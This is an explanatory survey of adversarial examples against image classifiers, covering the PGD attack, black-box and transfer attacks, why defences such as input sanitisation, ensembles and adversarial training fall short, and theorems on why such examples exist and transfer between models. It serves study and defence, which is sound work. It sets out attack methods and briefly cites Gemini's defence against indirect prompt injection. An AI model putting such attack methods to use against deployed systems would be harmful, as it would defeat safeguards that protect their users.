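# Why input sanitisation, ensembles and adversarial training fail against black-box and transferable attacks

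## Adversarial examples, attackers, defences and how success is measured

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually slightly, so that a machine-learning model gives a wrong answer. In the standard case, a classifier, which assigns each input to one of a fixed set of categories, labels a photograph correctly. An attacker then changes the pixel values by amounts a person would hardly notice, and the classifier labels the photograph as something else. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, lists similar attacks on speech recognition, video, text and malware detection. Researchers have proposed many defences, and others have broken most of them. Whether a defence works depends on what the attacker may change, what the attacker knows and how the tester counts successes.

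### The definition and the standard attack

Write x for the original input, y for its correct label and f for the classifier. An altered input x′ is an adversarial example if

‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε and f(x′) ≠ y

The left-hand condition limits the size of the change to ε (epsilon), the perturbation budget, and the right-hand condition requires a wrong answer. For images, the distance between x′ and x is usually the largest change to any single pixel value. Image files commonly store these values as whole numbers from 0 to 255, so a budget of 8/255 lets the attacker change every value by up to 8, about 3% of the full range.

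The size of the change is capped because a small enough change should not alter what the picture shows, so a changed answer must be the model's mistake. This cap only roughly reflects real threats. Someone trying to get malware past a scanner, for example, cares whether the file still runs, not whether it looks similar. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) concede this in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a guide to testing defences. They keep the definition because anyone can measure against it and because they think a model that fails this narrow test will almost certainly fail more realistic ones.

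To find x′, attackers borrow the machinery of training. During training a computer works out the loss, a number that is high when the model's answer is wrong, and adjusts the model's weights (its internal numbers) to bring the loss down. An attacker leaves the weights alone and adjusts the input to push the loss up. The gradient gives the direction: it is a list with one entry per pixel value, each entry being the rate at which the loss would change if that value rose a little. Projected gradient descent (PGD), the usual method, repeats a single update:

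xₜ₊₁ = Π[ xₜ + α · sign(∇L(f(xₜ), y)) ]

Read from the inside out, the formula computes the gradient ∇L at the current image and keeps only the sign of each entry. It then moves every pixel value by a small step α in that direction. Finally, the projection Π moves any value that is more than ε from the original back to that limit. These steps increase the loss, and the method is called "descent" because it descends on the negative of the loss. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, started from a random point within the budget. Their hardest attack on small colour photographs took 20 steps of size 2, with a budget of 8.

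Researchers had shown by 2004 that altered spam could evade simple filters, and in 2013 two groups independently developed attacks that use gradients. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) coined the term "adversarial examples", reported them in deep image networks, and showed that networks trained on different data often misread the same altered images. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2013, posted online in 2017) got malicious PDF files past detectors and described an attacker who cannot see the real detector and trains a substitute. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced the fast gradient sign method, which cuts the search to one step of size ε. With ε set to a quarter of the pixel range, that step made one network misread 89.4%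 of a set of handwritten digits.

### What the attacker knows

| Attacker | What the attacker has | How the attack proceeds |
|---|---|---|
| White-box | The target's architecture, weights and defence | Follows the target's own gradients |
| Transfer-only | A surrogate model, and no contact with the target | Makes the example on the surrogate, then uses it on the target |
| Score queries | The target's answers, with a confidence for each category | Keeps changes that shift the confidences the right way |
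| Label queries | The target's final answers only | Works from the points at which the answer flips |

The attackers below the first row are all black-box attackers, who cannot see the target's weights or gradients. A surrogate is a model that the attacker can inspect and uses in place of the target. In *Defense That Attacks*, Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) define the transfer-only case strictly, so that the attacker cannot query the target at all while preparing the example. Real attackers can combine queries with a surrogate. For example, Biggio and colleagues described an attacker who sends samples to the target and trains the surrogate on its answers. NIST regards black-box attacks as the most practical kind because they need only the interface that ordinary users have.

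A defence that holds against a white-box attacker should also hold against weaker ones, and Carlini and colleagues say that it does. In *Beware the Black-Box*, Mahmood, van Dijk and Gurevin (2020) object that published results do not always fit this claim, because some defences make the gradients useless to an attacker without removing the errors (gradient masking). The two positions are compatible, since a white-box attack that fails only because it relied on bad gradients is not the strongest one possible. An attack that does not use those gradients may still succeed.

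An adaptive attack is designed after the defence is fixed, by someone who knows how the defence works, and any attacker in the table can make one. For example, a transfer-only attacker who learns that the target compresses its images can compress images on the surrogate too. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) describes an adaptive attacker who has only score queries. This attacker expects the defence to set traps in the search and sometimes accepts a worse candidate to escape them. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) uses the more successful of two adaptive attacks as its main result. Usage varies, and Mahmood and colleagues reserve "adaptive black-box attack" for one whose surrogate learned from the defended target's answers.

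Security engineers routinely assume that the attacker knows how a defence works. Under this rule, known as Kerckhoffs' principle, a defence may rely only on a secret that is easy to replace and that nobody can extract by querying the system. Carlini and colleagues apply the principle even where the model's weights stay hidden. They accept randomness drawn afresh for each input, but not a fixed random vector added to every output, because an attacker can work out the vector by subtraction. Google's Gemini team reached a similar view while defending a language model against malicious instructions planted in the material it reads. According to *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), an attacker who knows which defence is running will probably tune the attack against it, and tests that leave this out can overstate security.

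### Four defences and their appeal

Input sanitisation tries to remove an attacker's changes from an input before the model receives it. Some methods compress, blur or resize the image. Others, called purification, rebuild the whole image with a learned model, usually a generative one. Adversarial changes are small and finely tuned, so coarse processing seemed likely to destroy them while leaving the image recognisable, and the defended model often would not need retraining.

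An ensemble combines the outputs of several models or defences by voting or averaging. An attacker then has to fool most of them with one input, which would be very hard if their mistakes were unrelated. Goodfellow and colleagues note that some early explanations attributed adversarial examples partly to insufficient model averaging. If that were right, an ensemble would address the cause.

Adversarial training makes adversarial examples during training and teaches the model their correct labels. Mądry and colleagues wrote the aim as a contest, in which training picks the weights θ that minimise the average, over inputs, of the worst loss any allowed change δ can cause:

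min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The attraction is that if this worst-case loss were close to zero, allowed changes could almost never fool the model.

In human review, a person checks the model's decisions on every input or only on the doubtful ones. NIST describes a commercial phishing-page detector that passes its uncertain cases to security analysts. The hope is that a person can still read an altered picture correctly and overrule the model, because an adversarial change is by definition too small to alter what the picture shows.

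### What testers count

Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary inputs that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it classifies correctly under attack. The attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs on which the attacker achieves their goal. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the model gives the attacker's chosen wrong answer, such as "harmless" for a malicious file. Targeted attacks are harder, so the two success rates are not comparable.

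A robust accuracy means little without its attacker, budget and number of steps, because the same network can score very differently under different attacks. Mądry and colleagues adversarially trained a network on the small colour photographs. Its clean accuracy was 87.3%, against 95.2% for the same design with ordinary training. Under a white-box attack with a budget of 8/255, its robust accuracy was 50.0% with seven steps and 45.8% with 20. Robust accuracy was 64.2% when the seven-step examples came from an independently trained copy of the network, and 86.0%, close to the clean accuracy, when they came from a copy trained only on ordinary images.

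The way testers count successes can also mislead. On the seven-step white-box figures, the attack success rate is 50% if every image counts, but about 43% if the tester leaves out images that the network misread before the attack, and papers differ on which they use. Averaging each attack separately is more misleading. If one attack fools the network on half the images and another fools it on the other half, robust accuracy is 50% against each, but someone who tries both can fool the network on every image. Carlini and colleagues therefore want testers to count an input as safe only if every attack fails on it.

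Even a "wrong answer" can be hard to define for models that answer in free text, including vision-language models, which take images as well as words. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, contrast the clear metrics for classifiers with current practice for language models, where a second model often judges whether an answer was harmful. They add that even the "toy" problem of robustness to small bounded changes is still largely unsolved.

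### Why the worst case decides

Most engineering tests estimate a system's average performance, which is not enough for security because the attacker chooses the input. Carlini and colleagues imagine a system that fails once in a billion cases. A million random trials would have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing the fault, but an attacker would search for it deliberately. When Szegedy and colleagues added random noise to handwritten digits until people could hardly read them, 51% were still classified correctly. Deliberately chosen changes about one-sixteenth as strong reduced that figure to zero.

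Computing the true worst case for a large network is usually infeasible, so testers run the best attacks they have. The robust accuracy they measure is an upper bound that a better attack could lower, so the result depends partly on the quality of the attacks. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) warns that flawed attack tests may invalidate the robustness guarantees built on them, at a time when the European AI Act sets robustness requirements for high-risk systems.

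If a defence stops 95% of attempts and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n gets through is 1 − 0.95ⁿ. That chance is 51% at 14 attempts, 90% at 45 and 99% at 90. A 95% block rate is therefore poor protection where a single success does the damage and attackers can retry without penalty, even though it would be good for a spam filter.

Real attempts are correlated, though, sometimes strongly. Mądry and colleagues tested a network trained to read handwritten digits, and its accuracy was 93.2% under one run of PGD. If 20 restarts from new random points had been independent, each with the same chance of success, accuracy would have fallen to about 24%. It fell only to 90.4%, because most images resisted every restart and the few that gave way tended to be the same ones. The formula therefore overstates the risk from an attacker who repeats one method on one input.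 It is more accurate for an attacker who can switch inputs or methods, such as a fraudster with several different forged documents. Once an attempt has worked, the attacker may be able to reuse it, and the 95% figure would then no longer apply.

The figure also doesn't show how often the defence wrongly flags legitimate behaviour. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of a defence that stops 95% of attacks but wrongly flags 40% of legitimate behaviour, which it calls impractical. According to the survey, most published evaluations of such agents omit the false-positive rate.

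### Three meanings of "fail"

People mean different things when they say a defence "failed". The harshest meaning is that the defended model does no better than an undefended one under a proper attack. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) found this for most of the 13 published defences they re-examined in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, even though nearly all of the original papers had included some kind of adaptive attack. Many of those tests reused an attack that had beaten an earlier defence.

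A defence can also bring a real gain that is too small to make a system secure. Mahmood and colleagues compared nine defences with undefended networks under black-box attack, and seven improved on them by less than 25%. The adversarially trained network that kept 45.8% robust accuracy is another example. Its developers called its robustness significant but "still far from satisfactory". How large a gain is needed depends on the use. A gain that would be worthless at a border gate might be worth having in a photo-sorting app, provided the loss of clean accuracy is tolerable.

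A defence may also improve robustness only against the attacks used to test it. Mądry and colleagues found that networks trained on one-step adversarial examples with a large perturbation budget became robust to those examples but not at all to PGD. The test is as much at fault as the defence in such cases, and the failure can stay hidden for years, until someone runs a stronger attack and finds that the gain is smaller than reported or absent.

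## Mathematical arguments from the size of the input space

A stronger attack can overturn a good test result because an attacker has far more inputs to choose from than any tester can try. Theorists have asked whether the size of the input space makes adversarial examples unavoidable, and their answers depend heavily on what they assume about the data.

### Counting the inputs

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size for classifiers, has 150,528 values. With a budget of 8/255, an attacker can raise or lower each value by up to 8 or leave it alone, which gives 17 choices per value and 17¹⁵⁰⁵²⁸, or about 10¹⁸⁵⁰⁰⁰, possible versions of a single photograph. Values close to 0 or 255 have fewer choices, but there are still far too many versions to check. The same is true of short texts. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and 20 tokens from a vocabulary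 of 50,000 can form about 10⁹⁴ strings.

A computer that had checked a billion images a second since the Big Bang would have covered about 10²⁶ of them, a tiny fraction of the input space. Training cannot cover the space either, so adversarial training uses a few points around each photograph and relies on the model behaving the same way at the rest.

However, a large number of possible inputs does not by itself prove that a model is vulnerable. Suppose a classifier sorts photographs into light and dark by their average brightness, and no allowed change can move that average by more than 8/255. Any photograph further than that from the dividing line keeps its label in every altered version, so the versions don't need to be tested. The size of the set only rules out checking every version by brute force, and whether the set contains an error depends on how the model's output varies across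 it.

### Many small changes that add up

Goodfellow and colleagues gave the simplest argument that such errors exist. It concerns a linear classifier, which multiplies each input value by a weight and adds the results to get a score. An attacker who knows the weights can raise every value that has a positive weight by ε and lower every value that has a negative one. All the changes then push the score the same way, and it rises by

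ε · m · n

where n is the number of values and m is the average size of a weight. The limit on each value stays fixed as images get larger, but the number of contributions grows.

Suppose m is 0.001. For the image above, with ε at 8/255, the score shifts by about 4.7. In logistic regression, a standard linear classifier that converts scores into probabilities, that shift can lower the confidence in an answer from 90% to 7%. If the attacker instead chooses the direction of each change at random, most of the contributions cancel. The typical shift is then ε · m · √n, or about 0.012 if the weights are all of similar size, and the confidence stays at 90%. The aligned change shifts the score 388 times as much as a typical random one, although both alter every value by the same amount. Tests with random noise do not reveal the problem because the noise almost never comes close to the effect of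 the aligned change.

Real data behave much like this example. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic regression to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% under their one-step attack, which changed each pixel by up to a quarter of the pixel range. Training a neural network on images with every pixel randomly moved up or down reduced its error rate on adversarial examples only from 89.4% to 86.2%. Adversarial training reduced it to 17.9%.

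The argument is incomplete because the shift grows with n only if the weights do not shrink to match. The brightness classifier is also linear, but each of its weights is 1/n, so the attacker can shift its score by no more than ε. Deep networks are also not linear, although Goodfellow and colleagues argued that designers make them nearly linear because this makes them easier to train. They added that a deep network, unlike a linear model, can at least represent a function that stays constant around each training image. Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, proved limits on the robustness of linear and quadratic classifiers that depend on a measure of how distinguishable the classes are. When that measure is small, no linear or quadratic classifier is robust, even if it is accurate.

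### Concentration of measure

Other theorems cover every classifier and make assumptions about the data instead. They rely on concentration of measure, a property of many high-dimensional spaces in which almost every random point lies close to any region that holds a sizeable share of the probability. The standard example is a sphere of radius 1. The squares of a point's n coordinates add up to 1, so each coordinate is typically only about 1/√n. In 500 dimensions, 95% of the surface therefore lies within 0.09 of any given equator.

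Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, also known as *Adversarial Spheres*, built a task on this fact. A model sees a point from one of two spheres with the same centre, of radius 1 and 1.3, and has to identify the sphere. For any model that misreads a share μ of the inner sphere, the average distance from a random point to the nearest error is at most about

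Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) / √n

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. Take 500 dimensions and an error rate of 1%. Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33 and √500 is 22.4, so the average distance is at most about 0.10, whereas two random points on the sphere are about 1.4 apart. The best arrangement for the defender is to gather all the errors into one round cap at a pole. Even then, a cap holding 1% of the surface reaches down to within about 0.10 of the equator, where most of the points are.

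Better accuracy raises this limit slowly. Cutting the error rate from 1% to one in a million only doubles it, to 0.21. One of the networks Gilmer and colleagues trained made no errors on 20 million random points, yet their attack found errors at an average distance of 0.18 on the inner sphere.

*The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2018) extended the result to any concentrated space, where any set containing at least half of the inputs is close to nearly all the others. The error region must be close to at least half of all inputs. Otherwise, more than half would be far from it, but concentration would also put them close to errors, which is a contradiction. An attacker can therefore reach an error from nearly any input in two small steps, first to an input near the error region and then into the region itself. For example, if a detector reads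 10,000 statistically independent features and is wrong on 1% of inputs, a bound used in the paper implies that changing 304 features, about 3%, is enough to reach an error from 99% of inputs. Real features are rarely independent, and an attacker usually cannot change them all freely.

Both theorems apply only to models that make some errors. When Gilmer and colleagues trained a simple network suited to the spheres task on unlimited data, it learned a perfect boundary and had no adversarial examples. With a million training examples, the same design made no errors on 20 million random points but still had adversarial examples.

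Two other theorems drop this condition by counting any nearby change of answer, whether or not the new answer is wrong. Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, assumed that images come from a smooth generator, which turns d random numbers into an image. Moving those numbers by a distance of 1 changes the image by at most L. For any classifier, if no class holds more than half of the images, at least 83% of them lie within 2L of an image that gets a different answer. A typical image has a length of about √d on the same scale, so 2L is small by comparison when d is large.

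Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, assumed instead that images spread out through a cube in which every value runs from 0 to 1. They measured changes by Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Take a class to which the classifier assigns no more than half of the cube, and let U be the class's highest density, which equals 1 when its images are perfectly spread out. The share of its images that the classifier misreads, or that lie within ε of a different answer, is at least

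1 − U · exp(−2πε²) / (2πε)

When U is 1, a distance of 1 reaches 99.97% of the images, although the diagonal of a unit cube with 150,528 dimensions is 388. According to *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026), results of this kind show that the mean square error of the change can become arbitrarily small as the number of dimensions rises.

One use of concentration needs no assumption about photographs, because the tester supplies the randomness. If the tester adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to every value of one photograph, and the model misreads 1% of the noisy copies, then at least half of the copies lie within a Euclidean distance of 0.23 of an error. This follows from an inequality that *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) applies to classifiers. The noise itself is far larger, with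 a length of about 39. Random noise rarely produces the worst change, but a small error rate under heavy noise is still evidence of errors very close by.

*Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks* (2025) applies a related geometric argument to the model instead of the data. It proves that convolutional networks, a common design for images, have adversarial examples when their weights are random, before any training.

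### How far real images fit the assumptions

Photographs are far from evenly spread. If each value in a class of images stayed within one half of its range, U would be at least 2¹⁵⁰˒⁵²⁸, and the cube formula would guarantee nothing until ε reached about 129, a third of the diagonal. The guarantee is weaker still for the usual kind of budget, which caps each value separately. At 8/255, the formula gives a share below zero even for perfectly evenly spread images, so it guarantees nothing on the most common benchmark. Shafahi and colleagues acknowledged this weakness and found sets that nearly match the formula, so a better proof could not improve it much in general.

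They also showed that higher resolution alone does not make images easier to attack. If each pixel of a handwritten digit becomes a block of identical pixels, the change needed to fool every possible classifier grows in proportion to the image's side length. In their experiments, small colour photographs with 3,072 values were much easier to attack than enlarged digits with 3,136. They attributed the difference to the greater complexity of photographs, and called the question of whether adversarial examples are inevitable "ill-posed" because the limit depends on the data, the attacker and the measure of distance.

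Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, estimated how much concentration could explain classifiers' vulnerability. They looked for an error region as large as a real classifier's, but with as few images as possible within the attacker's reach. Their method drew boxes around dense clusters of images and placed the errors outside the boxes. On the small colour photographs in CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255, about 29% of images lay in the region or within reach of it. Attacks on Mądry's adversarially trained network, which had a similar error rate on ordinary images, succeeded 53% of the time. Concentration can therefore account for roughly 29 of those 53 points at most. On handwritten digits the figures were much closer, at 8.3% and 10.7%. The estimate shows only that such a region exists, and training a classifier whose errors fall there might be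 infeasible.

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, raised a more direct objection. They measured the distance from each training image to the nearest training image of a different class, defining distance as the largest difference in any one pixel value. After they set aside a few duplicates and very noisy images, the smallest distances were well above the usual perturbation budgets.

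| Images | Usual budget | Smallest gap between classes | Half the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.37 |
| Small colour photographs (CIFAR-10) | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.11 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.05 |
| Larger photographs (Restricted ImageNet) | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.09 |

If classes are separated by a gap of 2r, a classifier that gives each input the label of the nearest class is robust to any perturbation smaller than r, half the gap. The perturbed image is still less than r from its own class and more than r from every other, so its label cannot change. For CIFAR-10, this allows perturbations of up to about 27/255, more than three times the usual limit. However, the classifier has to know the whole region that each class occupies, and a dataset is only a sample of that region. Yang and colleagues accept that images of different classes might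 lie closer together in an unlimited supply of images, but argue that such pairs are rare enough not to appear in the test sets. Their theorem is strong evidence against the view that accuracy and robustness must conflict on these images, though it gives no method for training the classifier.

Human vision is another difficulty for the inevitability theorems, because a theorem about every classifier also applies to people. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) points out that the changes that fool networks do not fool people. Experiments on human vision, covered later, make this more precise. Fawzi and colleagues concluded that if people are robust, natural images cannot come from a generator that is both smooth and very high-dimensional, so their theorem's assumption fails for the images people care about.

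Salvatore and colleagues therefore looked for the cause in the networks. They examined all the images that a network assigns to a class, such as "cat", with more than 90% confidence. To sample these images, they started from random noise and adjusted the pixels until the confidence passed 90%. By a standard measure of spread, the samples for a typical photograph classifier varied in over 130,000 of 150,528 possible dimensions, while real photographs of one class varied in about 20. Results for CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, were similarly high, even for a caption of random letters.

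A set that fills nearly every dimension passes close to almost any image, which would explain why a small change can make a network label a dog "cat". Across 18 networks, those with lower-dimensional sets tended to have higher robust accuracy. The explanation fits this evidence, but its formula describes idealised ellipsoids, and the correlation does not establish the cause. The sampling method also inflates the measured spread to some extent, because each search starts from new noise and stops as soon as it succeeds. Much of the variation may therefore come from the starting points.

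### From a theorem to a deployed model

A theorem about every classifier also applies to a system that compresses an image, passes it to five models and takes a vote, because the whole system is still one function from images to answers. If its inputs met the theorem's assumptions, no choice of sanitisation, ensemble or training could avoid the theorem's limit. The system could avoid it by declining to answer some inputs, for instance by passing the image to a person. Shafahi and colleagues note that an attacker could still do damage by pushing ordinary images into the "don't know" category.

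The theorems prove that an adversarial example exists, but they do not establish how hard it is to find. A black-box attacker still has to locate it through a surrogate or by sending queries. The theorems also do not show that a person would miss the change, because a change can be small in mathematical distance and still be visible.

These arguments are also poor predictors of how robust a particular model will be. Using a generator trained on CIFAR-10, Fawzi and colleagues calculated that for at least a quarter of images, some change of no more than 10% of the image's length must alter any classifier's answer. For the quarter of images that were easiest to attack, a change of 0.02% was enough to fool an ordinary network, and 0.2% was enough to fool an adversarially trained one. Even the adversarially trained network was 50 times below the 10% ceiling, so something else was limiting its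 robustness. The main candidates are the amount of training data, the computation required and the size of the model.

### Limits from data, computation and model size

*Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) studies two classes of artificial data with d values per input. Each value is a weak signal, with a typical size of 1 and the opposite sign in the other class, plus noise of a size up to about d^¼. A single labelled example is enough to build a linear classifier with an error rate of 1% or less, because the signals add up over many values.

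Most of what that classifier has copied from its one example is noise, though, and an attacker can align a change with the noisy weights just as in Goodfellow's argument. Averaging k examples shrinks the noise by a factor of √k. Ignoring constants, the attack stops working once k reaches about ε²√d, and Schmidt and colleagues proved that no learning method can do much better. For a fixed ε, robust learning therefore needs on the order of √d times as much data, and √d is 388 for the image at the start of this section. The proof needs only one fixed change per class, which does not depend on the learned model, so an attacker would not have to see the model to fool it.

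Their experiments on CIFAR-10 fit this account. An adversarially trained network learned to classify its training images correctly under attack, but its robust accuracy on new images was only 47%. (How robustness grows with data in practice belongs to the experiments on adversarial training.)

The number of extra examples needed for robustness depends on the data, however. Schmidt and colleagues also analysed inputs whose values are all +1 or −1, much like black-and-white images of digits. Linear classifiers again needed many more examples to be robust, but rounding every value to +1 or −1 before classification removed this need. This form of input sanitisation works because the true data have only two values to round to, which is not the case for photographs.

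By contrast, *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (September 2026) proves that robust learning needs no more examples than ordinary learning, up to a constant factor, when each has to succeed on the hardest possible data distribution. This is compatible with the earlier result because Schmidt and colleagues chose data on which ordinary learning needs unusually few examples, which leaves room for a large gap. In the new theorem both kinds of learning face their worst case, where ordinary learning already needs many examples. Neither result establishes how much extra data robust learning needs on photographs.

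Even with enough data, learning a robust classifier may take too much computation. In *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators*, Bubeck, Lee and colleagues (2018) constructed a task for which a classifier exists that tolerates changes about as large as the inputs. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient algorithm can learn the task. Three of them had earlier proved a weaker version that ruled out only algorithms working from statistical summaries of the data. These results show that a robust classifier can exist even when no efficient algorithm can find it, which is one possible explanation for the gap that Yang and colleagues left open. However, the hardness comes from cryptography built into the task, and nobody has shown that recognising photographs is hard for the same reason.

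Size may matter as well. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, considered models that fit noisy training data closely, and asked how smooth such a model can be. In a smooth model, a small change to the input can cause only a small change in the output. For N training examples with d values each and a model with p parameters (adjustable numbers), the steepest slope must be at least of the order of

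√(N · d / p)

Fitting N examples takes roughly N parameters, but fitting them smoothly takes about N · d. Again leaving constants aside, a million images of 150,528 values each would take a million parameters to fit and about 150 billion to fit smoothly. By this argument, many networks that fit their training data perfectly are too small to do so smoothly.

The law assumes that the data are spread out in much the same way as in the concentration theorems, so the same doubt about photographs applies. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) drops that assumption and concludes that a number of parameters proportional to N may be enough for data in general. *Does Order Matter* (2026) describes later proofs that extend the original law to the losses most classifiers use in training. Even where the law holds, it gives only a minimum model size. A larger model could be smooth, but ordinary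 training does not reward smoothness and may never produce a smooth model.

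## Why an attack made on one model works on another

Black-box attackers can often find adversarial examples using a surrogate model, because examples made on one model tend to fool others that do the same job. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018) puts the share that transfers anywhere from a few percent to almost 100%, depending on the models and the data. Researchers have proposed several partly compatible explanations for transfer: the nearly linear behaviour of networks, patterns in the training data, overlap between the changes that fool different models, and similar gradients across models.

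### Nearly linear models

Goodfellow and colleagues extended their linear argument to explain why attacks transfer. If a model is close to linear, any input change that points even roughly along its weights shifts the score, so the changes that work fill a broad region. They suggested that networks trained for one task all come to resemble a linear classifier trained on the same data. Different samples of the data give that classifier similar weights, so different networks should misclassify the same altered inputs and often give the same wrong answer.

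Goodfellow and colleagues made adversarial examples on a deep network that read handwritten digits, then gave them to two simpler models, a linear classifier and a radial basis function (RBF) network, which is confident only about inputs close to a stored pattern. On images that both the deep network and the linear classifier misread, the two chose the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time. For the deep network and the RBF network, the figure was 54.3%. Random choice among nine wrong digits would give about 11%, so even the RBF network agreed with the deep network far more often than chance. Goodfellow and colleagues took this as a sign that the RBF network is partly linear too, but the agreement could also arise because some digits look alike, and the experiment can't separate the two causes.

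Later tests of the linear account point in different directions. *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* (2023) let PGD change an image only along k randomly chosen directions out of n. If the budget ε limits the Euclidean length of the change, a linear classifier predicts that success depends only on

ε · √(k/n)

An attacker confined to a quarter of the directions should therefore need twice the perturbation budget, and the image classifiers in the experiments followed this rule closely. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested a stricter version of the account. Many networks are made of linear pieces, and the stricter version assumes that an image and its adversarial copy lie on the same piece. The path between them crossed many pieces, more than a path in a random direction did. Both results can hold if the pieces have similar slopes,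 because the network is then roughly linear along the path.

### Fragile features in the data

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, looked for the cause in the data. They define a feature as any number f(x) that a model could compute from an image x. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, and f scaled to average zero, a feature is useful if

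E[ y · f(x) ] > 0

so that its sign tends to match the label. It is robustly useful if this average stays above zero even after an attacker has made the most damaging allowed change to each image. Some features pass the first test and fail the second, and Ilyas and colleagues call them non-robust, or fragile. Ordinary training rewards a model for using anything that predicts the label, so it has no reason to prefer a dog's ears to a faint texture that nobody can see. Two models trained on similar data will probably learn many of the same fragile features, and a change that flips those features will fool both.

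Their main experiment tested whether adversarial changes contain information that also holds for ordinary images. They trained a network on CIFAR-10, then picked a class for every training image, altered the image slightly until the network assigned it that class, and relabelled it to match. A picture of a dog might now be labelled "cat", which a person would see as a labelling mistake. The changes had a Euclidean length of at most 0.5, or about 2.3/255 per value if spread evenly. They then trained a new network on only these images and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled ones.

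In one version they picked the new class at random. In the other they shifted every class to the next one in a fixed order.

| Training images | Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images | Accuracy on ordinary Restricted ImageNet images |
|---|---|---|
| Original images, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, shifted labels | 43.7% | 64.4% |

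Guessing would score about 10%. The shifted version is the harder test because everything visible in an image points to the wrong label. A network that learned from the visible content would label every dog as the next class and score close to zero. The actual network scored 43.7%, so it must have learned something about what real cats and dogs look like from the invisible changes.

The random version is less conclusive. Goh (2019) calculated in *Robust Feature Leakage* that visible features could account for at least 23.5 points of an 88% accuracy. The random labels are initially unrelated to what the images show, but an attack that pushes an image towards "cat" may also make it look slightly more like a cat, and a network can learn from that. In the shifted version, this slight change is far too weak to outweigh the visible dog.

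To link the experiment to transfer, Ilyas and colleagues also trained five network designs on the relabelled images, which they had made with a design called ResNet-50. When the designs were instead given ordinary training, ResNet-50's adversarial examples most often fooled those that had learned most from the relabelled images. Shared fragile features would produce this pattern, though five designs and one source network are a small sample.

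Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that other adversarial examples contain no such features. His attack pushed the target network towards a chosen wrong class while keeping ten other networks of the same design on the right one. With a perturbation budget of 8/255, both this attack and standard PGD fooled the target about 99% of the time. On a freshly trained network, PGD's examples produced the chosen class 52.1% of the time and Nakkiran's 0.8%. He then repeated the relabelling experiment with shifted labels. A network trained on PGD's examples reached 23.7% accuracy on ordinary images, while one trained on his examples reached 2.5%. The network trained on his examples had learned to match the visible content to the shifted label, which it gave 75.9% of the time.

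Nakkiran also built a task with no fragile features: telling black images from white ones. Each pixel carries a little noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A simple classifier can withstand changes of 0.9 on a scale where black is −1 and white is +1. A network trained until it had memorised the wrong labels changed its output on almost every test image after a change of 0.01. A network stopped after a single pass through the data was robust, so the vulnerability in this task comes entirely from overfitting.

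In *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues accepted both results and said they had never meant that every adversarial example is a feature. They argued that Nakkiran's examples strengthen the link between features and transfer, since a new network learns nothing from the examples that don't transfer. This seems right, because a defender who removed every bug of Nakkiran's kind would still face the examples that a transfer attacker uses.

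### Overlapping directions and nearby boundaries

Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, measured how many separate ways a model can be fooled at a given image, and how many of them also work on a second model. They looked for directions in which to change the image that were at right angles to one another, so that none duplicated another. If each direction must be at least α times as effective as the gradient, there can be at most 1/α² of them. For example, if a fifth of the gradient's effect is enough to change the model's answer, an image with enough pixels has 25 such directions.

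The experiments used models that read handwritten digits, and the changes had a Euclidean length of up to 5, or about 0.18 per pixel if spread evenly. For two fully connected networks, an older and simpler design, the experiments found an average of 44 directions that fooled the first network, and about 25 of these also fooled the second. Random mixtures of the directions fooled the first network 99% of the time and the second 89%. For two convolutional networks, the experiments found only 15 directions that fooled the first, and about two of these also fooled the second. A single step along the gradient still transferred between these networks in 68% of cases, so attacks can transfer even when two networks share few of these directions.

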